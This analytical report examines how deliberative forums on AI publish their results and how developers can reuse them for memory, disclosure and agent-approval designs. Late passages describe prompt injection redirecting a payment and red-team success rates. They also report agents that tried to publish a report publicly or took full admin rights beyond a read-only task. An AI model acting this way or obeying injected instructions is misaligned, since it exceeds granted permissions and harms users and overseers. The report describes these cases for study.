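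Briefing materials show what participants had learned before they answered. It also helps to know what kind of AI they had in mind. For the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab defined an agent as AI that responds to prompts "by performing actions for you, or on your behalf," which could describe an assistant that sets an alarm when asked. The lab's 2025 definition added reasoning and planning, which suggests a much more independent system. People in the two forums may therefore have pictured different products when they answered questions about "agents."

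In the EPFL AI Center's Swiss survey, 70% of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year, but only 8% had used an AI health or fitness application. Most of their opinions about AI in medicine must therefore have come from something other than using one.

Any claim about what "the public" thinks is limited to the population asked and the date, and the full distribution of answers shows how strongly people hold their views. In Taiwan's 2024 poll, participants rated proposals from 0 to 10, and the organizers counted every answer from 6 to 10 as support, so a group that all answered 6 would show the same 100% support as a group that all answered 10. For the proposal to test language models for information integrity, the Ministry of Digital Affairs gives both the average rating (8.19) and the share in support (87.9%). If the remaining 12.1% chose ratings between 0 and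 5, the supporters must have averaged between 8.6 and 9.3. The support was therefore strong as well as widespread.

Participants' reasons help a developer with situations that no question covered. Individual-level data, with one row for each anonymous participant, let outsiders recheck the results or leave out part of the sample. Taiwan's poll shows why someone might want to leave part of it out. In describing the method, the ministry says the organizers also had a provisional plan to recruit about 50 digital professionals, in five groups, through companies and social networks. In the results, it lists 12 such groups and 104 digital workers. If a file recorded how each person had joined, a reader could remove those recruited for their work and see whether the results changed.

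A license matters when somebody wants to copy material instead of citing it. Anyone can generally quote a percentage, but a company that wants to train a model on thousands of participants' written answers needs to know whether the license allows it.

### How the records compare

In this table, "yes" means a reader can use the item as published, "part" means the organizers describe it or publish only some of it, and "no" means their results pages do not provide it. The scores for the 2024 forum and the Industry-Wide Forum are based on the public summaries. Stanford also has a full report on each forum, which probably fills many of the gaps.

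| What a reader needs | Meta 2023 | Meta 2024 | Industry-Wide 2025 | Taiwan 2023 | Taiwan 2024 | Global Dialogues | Swiss assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Yes | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Options and trade-offs | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Briefing materials | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | Part |
| Population and date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
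| Distribution of answers | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | No |
| Reasons | Part | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| Individual-level data | No | No | No | Part | No | Yes | No |
| License or permission | Part | No | No | Part | No | Part | No |
| AI systems in mind | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |

Meta's wearables forum would score much like the 2023 forum, because Stanford published its results statement by statement.

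The Global Dialogues have the best data but the least deliberation. Forums whose participants studied the subject for longer have published less of what those participants said, so a developer who wants well-considered opinions may have to accept less documentation.

Briefing materials are a weak point in all of these records. The organizers of the deliberative polls say who vetted the materials and describe the contents, but their results pages do not reprint them. Publishing them would take little work, because they already exist and contain no personal information.

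### What is available as of October 2026

The most complete document is Stanford's report on the 2023 forum, a PDF with an appendix showing how participants and the control group rated the proposals before and after the event. Stanford also publishes the final reports on the 2024 forum and the Industry-Wide Forum, and Meta links to them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum lists Alice Siu as the contact for a full briefing.

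Data files are rarer. The Collective Intelligence Project promises that the Global Dialogues dataset "will always be open-source for anyone to build on." Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, used open data from the 2023 event to build an interactive visual report.

Open data also make it easier to read too much into small national samples. The "Atlas of AI Sentiment", a winning entry in the Collective Intelligence Project's challenge, maps opinion in more than 40 countries. Even if its creator pooled 6,000 participants from several rounds, the average would be no more than 150 per country.

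Transcripts exist for Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, but their use is limited. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in online deliberation, draws on both forums. Its researchers could not cleanly match the transcripts to the survey questions, so they used these forums only to study overall changes in opinion. They could have done more if the organizers had marked which proposal each part of a conversation was about. The study also describes the assignment of people to treatment and control groups as random, which Stanford's report on the 2023 forum does not mention.

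Sometimes there is a good reason not to publish a transcript. The Swiss members agreed to keep their internal discussions confidential, which probably made it easier for them to speak freely or change their minds. Organizers who want both privacy and a useful record could publish a short list of the arguments for and against each proposal without saying who made them.

Translations also need care. The English version of Taiwan's report dates its population figures to "January 113," because 2024 is year 113 in Taiwan's official calendar. The same report says that the organizers weighted the answers by "ranking," although the method is called raking. Readers can work out both of these, but a mistranslated proposal would be harder to notice. Meta's 2023 forum took place in four languages and its 2024 forum in a different set of four, so only some participants saw the English wording.

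Links can also break, and a page can change while its address stays the same. Meta's page on the 2024 forum shows why anyone who relies on one of these records should save a dated copy.

### Two summaries of the 2024 forum

Participants in the 2024 forum considered 19 proposals in five countries. To give the support for each one before and after deliberation, a report would need 190 percentages. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab condensed them into four findings for its 2025 release:

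- participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls
- they preferred agents tailored to a culture or region
- they favored humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues
- across topics, they consistently favored transparency and user control

Meta's page on the forum, updated on 17 March 2026, includes only memory and cultural tailoring from this list. It also reports support for agents that ask clarifying questions, but omits humanlike agents and emotional cues. It mentions transparency and user control only as conditions for memory, although Stanford found support for them across topics.

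Developers therefore learn different things about emotional cues depending on which document they read. They would not know from Meta's page that the forum had discussed the subject. They might conclude from Stanford's release that participants approved unconditionally of agents that pick up on emotional cues and respond in humanlike ways. Only CDDRL's longer brief adds that participants preferred users to know when an agent is doing this. A developer who had read only the release could build an agent that reads users' moods without telling them, and cite the forum in good faith as support.

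Meta does not explain the omission. Approval of humanlike agents suits a company that offers AI companions, so Meta was not obviously hiding bad news. It may have wanted a shorter page, or it may have wanted to avoid the subject after the 2025 reports about romantic chatbots.

Meta's page also frames the remaining findings differently. It says "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon, AI will be more tailored to the individual, and the consultation was a step toward understanding people's views along the way. Neither Stanford's release nor CDDRL's brief mentions superintelligence. Participants discussed agents that remember conversations and carry out tasks, and their approval of those agents doesn't show that they want a far more capable system tailored to them.

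Meta and CDDRL also describe the participants differently. Meta says the forum gathered feedback from "Meta's users," while CDDRL describes representative samples of the general population. If Meta were right, the results would be weak evidence of what people who don't use its products think, and another company would have less reason to rely on the results.

### Which uses each record allows

The simplest use of these records is to cite a principle from them in a behavior specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should act. The citation needs the principle's wording, the population consulted, the date and the level of support. The 2023 forum and Taiwan's 2024 poll provide all four. The Swiss proposals have an authoritative French text but no vote counts, so a developer can say that the assembly approved a proposal but not by how much. From a summary of the Industry-Wide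 Forum, a developer can cite the direction of opinion, such as the preference for culturally tailored agents, but should not call it a large majority.

Test cases need a specific situation and a way to tell a good response from a bad one. Proposals that differ in a single detail are the easiest to turn into test cases, and the 2023 forum has several such pairs, such as memory with and without notice. Participants' own words can suggest realistic situations, which is one reason the Collective Intelligence Project can use its dialogues to build tests of models. Most of Taiwan's proposals are unsuitable because they concern a platform's services or the government's powers. For example, a tester can't tell from a model's replies whether a platform has a good appeals process.

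None of these records is well suited to training a model directly on preferences. Developers usually do this with comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Participants in these forums instead rated general statements or voted on each other's answers. Even if Stanford released every individual answer from 2023, there would be at most 58,710 (1,545 participants × the same 38 proposals), and none would be about an actual reply. A developer could write pairs of replies and use the forum's results to decide which is better, but many of those decisions would still be the developer's own. Written principles are easier to use in training, as Anthropic's constitution project showed.

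Repeating a survey requires its exact questions and answer scale. With these, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) could test whether chatbots change people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. The study used more than 30 proposals from the 2023 forum and others from three American polls on climate, taxes, benefits and elections. Each of its 4,088 American participants rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models, and rated them again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model. The rest talked about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of using a chatbot.

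On the forum's questions, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had during the forum (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The spread of answers grew slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group, whereas it had shrunk in the original polls.

Hewitt and colleagues reprint the English wording of the proposals, so other researchers can ask the same questions. But they must have had more than Stanford's published tables, because they calculated how the gap between Democrats and Republicans changed during the polls. They warn against using their benchmark as a training target, since a chatbot could move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by very different means.

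### One recommendation, four uses

The 2023 proposal on deletion is a good example because its record is unusually complete. It would let chatbots draw on past conversations to give users the best experience, if users are notified and can view and delete their chat history. After deliberation, support ranged from 78.0% of participants in the United States to 87.8% in Spain.

A developer could write this principle into a specification: "The assistant may use earlier conversations to personalize its replies if the user has received notice and can see and delete them." To cite the participants' views honestly, the developer would need to add that they were adults in four countries judging chatbots in October 2023. The developer could not claim that they wanted the assistant to ask for permission first.

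The principle also leads to a test. A user mentions that he is looking for a new job, and a week later asks for help planning his month. The assistant may bring up the job search only if he has received notice about memory. If he has deleted the earlier conversation, it should behave as if he had never mentioned the job search.

In the last case, the job search might remain after the conversation is gone, because some assistants keep a separate list of facts about the user. The proposal mentions only "chat history," and the published results do not show whether participants also expected the list to disappear. A cautious tester would require the list to be deleted too, but should present this as their own reading of the proposal.

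For training, the developer could write many pairs of replies in which one reply uses a memory that the user doesn't know about, and mark that reply as worse. The 2023 results support this, because no more than 37.9% of participants in any country accepted memory without notice. The results do not help the developer choose between two replies that both give notice, one in a brief phrase and the other in a full paragraph.

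A researcher could already repeat the question in the United States with the same wording and scale. They would need the translations that participants saw to repeat it in Brazil, Germany or Spain, and the 50-page information pack to repeat the deliberation as well.

The 2024 forum's recommendation that users actively choose what an agent remembers is more relevant to today's agents. CDDRL includes a chart of support for the different options, but its summary doesn't make clear whether an active choice means approving each memory or turning on a setting, which would be very different products. The exact wording of the 19 proposals would probably settle this, so a developer should check it in Stanford's full report before building either one.

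## Testing whether an old recommendation still applies

A developer who has found the exact wording of a recommendation still has to decide whether it fits a system that participants never saw. Discarding every result when a new model comes out would leave almost nothing to use, because companies release models faster than anyone can organize deliberative polls. But a developer who keeps citing "user control" regardless of what the system does may use a percentage from 2023 to defend a product that participants never discussed.

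### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure is a synthesis of lessons from these forums, not an established method.

1. Write down the recommendation in its original wording, with the date and the population.
2. List what it took for granted about the system, its users, anyone else it affects and the law.
3. Separate the value participants expressed from the means they were offered for serving it.
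4. Check which of the assumed facts have changed.
5. Look for a later forum or survey that asked again.
6. Apply the recommendation as it stands, adapt the means, or ask the public anew.

Separating the value from the means takes the most judgment, because participants usually rated the two together. Someone who supported a delete button may have cared about privacy, or may have wanted a way to correct the chatbot's mistakes. Participants' reasons would show which, but organizers often don't publish them. The next best evidence is the difference in support between two proposals that differ in one detail.

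A recommendation can stand as it is if none of the changes affects why people supported it. If their reason still holds but the recommended method no longer serves it, the developer should adapt the method. The public needs to be asked a new question when a change creates a trade-off that participants never weighed, or affects people whom the original question left out. Sometimes a change in the law is enough to require a new question, as when Colorado replaced the AI Act covered in Stanford's poll.

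### How a model is built and what it does

Many technical changes don't affect whether a recommendation still applies. In 2023, about three quarters of participants in each country wanted information chatbots to prioritize predictable answers. Someone who asks a chatbot when a train leaves sees the answer, not the training data or network design behind it, so this recommendation still applies even if a company replaces the whole model.

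How an AI system is built matters when people based their advice on a weakness in the technology. When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the results of the Industry-Wide Forum, it wrote that participants "currently" favor agents for low-risk tasks and linked the safeguards they wanted to "this early phase" of agents. Any participants who were cautious about medical tasks because agents make mistakes would have less reason to object to a more accurate agent, but any who wanted to make medical decisions themselves would have the same reason as before. The public summaries do not show which reason was more common.

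Changes in what a system does and whom it affects are more likely to make advice outdated. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab noted that AI moved beyond text to images, video and audio between the 2023 and 2024 forums. Audio alone can make a rule about notices outdated, because someone on the phone can't see a line of text at the top of a chat window.

### Disclosure when an agent contacts other people

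In 2023, the most popular time for a chatbot to tell users that it is a bot was "the first time they register." This option assumes that the person who needs the notice has an account and chose to open a chatbot. The option of giving no notice also came with a reason that only makes sense for such a person: "users should assume responses are AI-generated," in the wording published by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

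Participants wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI. That goal still applies when an AI agent emails a landlord for a user, but a notice at registration reaches only the user.

The agent also creates a conflict of interest. A notice to users is at worst a little tedious for them, but a notice to the landlord could leave the user without a reply if the landlord ignores messages from machines. Participants who chose how often to notify users did not have to weigh one person's convenience against another's right to know.

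Participants considered a similar question when they discussed chatbots that help users with their human relationships, and most leaned toward telling the other person. CDDRL reports similar findings from 2024. The 2025 participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, but Meta's summary doesn't show whether they were also thinking of people who receive an agent's messages.

This is enough to adapt the recommendation to say that an agent should identify itself in its first message to a stranger or at the start of a call. Forkast reports that a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) calls for digital agent identifiers. A booking website could read these automatically, but a person answering the phone would still need to hear a spoken notice.

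The forums give less guidance on messages that an agent sends under the user's own name. The Collective Intelligence Project describes this as the blurred boundary between "acting for us and acting as us." A landlord would probably not expect to be told that software had corrected the spelling in a tenant's email, but might feel deceived if an agent had negotiated for a week in the tenant's name. A developer would have to ask people at what point between these cases the user stops being the author.

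### Memory across many applications

At least 78% of participants in every country supported the 2023 proposal on memory with notice and deletion. That proposal was written for a fairly simple product, and assistants, including Meta's own, have changed a lot since then.

| What the 2023 proposal assumed | What Meta's assistant does |
|---|---|
| The chatbot remembers conversations with the user | It also draws on the user's social media activity |
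| Conversations stay with the chatbot | Meta shares some messages with outside partners to get better answers |
| The purpose is a better experience for the user | Meta also uses conversations to choose advertisements |
| The user can see and delete the chat history | The user can see and delete a list of remembered details |

*Meta AI Expands 'Memory' to Personalize Chatbot Recommendations* describes the first change, a feature for Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp in the United States and Canada. A Meta help page describes the partners and the list of details.

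The third change was the hardest for participants to anticipate. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, points out in a letter that Meta did not disclose this use until two years after it launched its generative AI features. EPIC argues that conversations with AI are far more sensitive than ordinary behavioral data because they can reveal personal relationships or mental health concerns. If so, notice and deletion matter more now than they did in 2023.

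But deletion becomes harder when an assistant works in several applications. An assistant asked to arrange a medical appointment might read an email from the clinic, add the visit to a shared calendar and tell a colleague that the user will be away. If the user then deletes the conversation, the calendar entry and the message remain, so a delete button that only clears the chat history no longer gives users the control that participants supported.

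Other answers offer guidance on permission, especially the 2024 participants' preference for actively choosing what an agent remembers. A developer could therefore adapt the recommendation so that the assistant may carry a detail from one application to another only if the user has switched this on for both. The adapted version would also require the assistant to delete every copy it controls and tell the user which copies it cannot reach. Participants' answers support the permission rule quite directly, but the rule on copies is the developer's own extension of what participants said about chat history.

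Neither rule protects the other people in a user's messages. A friend who writes to the user about a divorce gets no notice from the assistant and no list of details to delete. The 2023 proposals on memory mention only "the user," so a developer can't infer from them what participants would have wanted for the friend.

### Final approval when agents work for hours

Stanford describes the Industry-Wide Forum's main safeguard for medical and financial tasks as "requiring approval before finalizing an action," while Meta describes it as "requiring final approval." Stanford's wording could mean a prompt for every action, while Meta's could mean a single prompt at the end of a task. These would be nearly the same for an agent that fills in one form, but not for one that works all day. Both also depend on the user being available to respond and reading the request before approving it.

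In February 2026, Anthropic used data from its coding agent, Claude Code, to study how long agents work by themselves. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the median turn, or stretch of uninterrupted work, lasted 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only about one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, publishes "time horizons" for AI models. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic explains that these measure how long a task would take a human, not how long the model runs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, cites METR's estimate that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In May 2026, METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

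Some runs last several hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes leaving a model to work for hours on a large task and mentions a customer, Nuro, whose research agents run overnight. It doesn't give the share of runs that last this long, so such long runs may still be rare.

The number of approvals in such a run depends on how fast the agent acts and which actions need approval:

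approvals = running time × actions per hour × share of actions that need approval

An agent that takes one action every 30 seconds for eight hours would take 960 actions. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* cites Anthropic's study as finding that 0.8% of actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. The agent would then need approval about eight times. The 30-second pace is an assumption, so the table also shows a faster and a slower agent.

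| Time between actions | Approvals in eight hours if every action counts | Approvals if only irreversible actions count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 23 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 2 |

If each approval takes 15 seconds, 960 approvals take four hours, half of the agent's working day, while eight take two minutes. With 960 approvals, a person has to answer every 30 seconds and can't leave the agent unattended.

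The 0.8% is an average for all kinds of agents, and nearly half of the activity in the study was software engineering, where changes are easy to reverse. The share would be much higher for an agent that answers customers. If one action in ten were an email, 96 of the 960 actions would be irreversible.

### Whether people read what they approve

People mostly don't catch mistakes by reviewing every action, which weakens the case against asking for fewer approvals. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To see whether people would notice a bad one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

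Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The software blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run without interruption. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also finds it believable that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

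People seem to take approval more seriously when they can judge a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger the user spotted, but they still suggest that users read plans before answering.

For a long run, a developer could therefore adapt the forum's recommendation by having the agent ask the user to approve the plan at the start and each irreversible action later. This also fits the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that people want mistakes to be easy to undo. But even a reversible action can have serious consequences. For example, an agent could move a user's savings into another account and move them back a week later, after the user had missed a mortgage payment. Since participants were worried about medical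 and financial tasks, the agent should ask before any major step in those areas, even if it can be undone.

Auto mode goes further, because it replaces most of the user's approvals with a software check. Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that it would soon become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams, although the safety data cover only Claude Code. Participants may have wanted final approval both to stop mistakes and to keep the decision in their own hands. In Anthropic's test, software did much better than people at stopping dangerous commands, but it can't determine whether a patient would prefer another doctor or whether a family would rather save its money than spend it. The 2025 forum therefore doesn't support replacing the user's approval with a software check. Organizers of a new forum could ask participants directly about this change and give them the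 error rates for both methods.

### Whether deliberated opinions last

The participants may have changed even if the system hasn't. The best-known test of this, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), concerns American politics. It followed up on America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys.

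The follow-up focused on the 26 of the event's 47 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats disagreed most. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By the end of the weekend, participants' average scores had changed significantly in all five areas, moving right on the economy and left on the rest. Ten months later, much of the change had disappeared. The scores still differed significantly from those before the event, but the lasting effect of taking part appeared to "wash out" when the researchers compared participants with the control group.

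The effect on political behavior lasted longer. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes another experiment with a one-year follow-up, but it too concerns voting.

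Fishkin and colleagues argue that participants' return to their earlier opinions does not undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. They say the advice does not become worse because people later forget the reasons for it. This is a good defense of using the advice. A developer can still say that people who studied this question in 2023 preferred deletion, even if their opinions have since changed, but needs newer evidence to say that people prefer deletion now.

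A developer can use the figures from before the event to check how much support would be lost if every participant went back to their first answer. In that case, memory with notice and deletion would still have 67.3% to 78.2% support across the four countries, and memory without notice would still lack a majority in all of them. Spanish support for humanlike chatbots in general would drop from a 53.7% majority to 37.7%. The advice on memory is therefore much safer to reuse than the Spanish result.

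America in One Room can't show how quickly opinions about AI fade. Its participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign, and the follow-up covered the most partisan proposals, where the pull back toward old opinions was probably strongest. Opinions about a chatbot's memory may face less such pressure. But Meta's participants spent about six hours in online sessions rather than a long weekend together, so the event may have made less of an impression. They have also had years of new experience with AI since. The study does show that a follow-up needs a control group, because without one the remaining change would have looked like a lasting effect. Stanford's report on the 2023 forum includes no later follow-up of the participants or the control group.

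Surveys that repeat questions about AI give more direct evidence, although they usually involve no deliberation. The University of Maryland found that 80% of Americans favored requiring labels on publicly shared deepfakes, compared with 83% in 2024. Support for banning deepfakes in political advertisements was also 80%, down from 84%. Opinion may have changed so little because people already understood the harm and the remedy.

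The wearables forum also asked who should set the rules in a future where AI glasses are common. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that 66.3% of Americans would then let people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, compared with 67.9% when asked about the present. Support for letting governments decide was 37.0% for the future and 38.9% for the present. Like the answers about capture, the answers about the future are only guesses.

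### Why an old answer may no longer hold

The forums' most consistent finding, support for consent and user control, is also one of the vaguest. A user who approves every command has control, but so does one who lets the agent run and can stop it at any time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Both habits fit the principle, so it gives a developer little help in choosing which one to design for. A developer can test a principle before relying on it by naming a realistic product it would rule out. "Users should have control" rules out very little. A more specific principle, such as "users should be able to delete what the assistant remembers", would exclude any assistant with a permanent memory.

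Preferences may also change as people use a product. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 did so in over 40%. This looks like growing trust, though people who dislike autonomous agents may have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions. The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

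These users have experience of working with an agent every day, which most forum participants lacked. In the wearables forum, 57.9% of American participants spent no time using AI tools for work or school. But the users' behavior doesn't necessarily show their considered judgment. Someone who clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time may be tired, and might still want the agent to ask before it spends money. There is also some reason to doubt that experience changes people's views very much, since participants in the 2023 forum who had used chatbots and those who hadn't mostly held similar views.

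Participants also can't weigh harms that nobody has shown them. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Willison worries about this more than about accidents. A hidden instruction could change the recipient of a payment before the agent asks for approval, and the request would look normal to the user. Neither Stanford's nor Meta's summary of the 2025 forum mentions the problem. The risk also varies between products. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its own automated reviewer, was 5.83%. A safeguard that participants would accept for one agent might not be enough for another released the same summer.

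Other harms come from the agent's attempts to finish a task. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. In another, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions. A person who imagines an agent booking a flight would probably think of a wrong date or price, and might not think of the agent giving itself more power than the task required.

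New benefits can also change the balance. An agent that works overnight is useful because nobody has to watch it, so frequent requests for approval are a much bigger problem for its user than for someone booking a flight. Eight in ten participants in the Global Dialogues accepted slower performance in exchange for being asked first in high-stakes settings. They might answer differently if the delay meant that an agent stopped at midnight and did nothing until they approved its next step in the morning.

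A developer who needs to ask again will learn much more by repeating the old question alongside the new one. Half of the sample could rate the 2023 proposal on memory in its original wording, and the other half could rate a version about an assistant that works across several applications. If the first half answers as people did in 2023, opinion has probably not changed much. The gap between the two halves would then show how much the new use matters. With 400 people in each half, a gap of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance.
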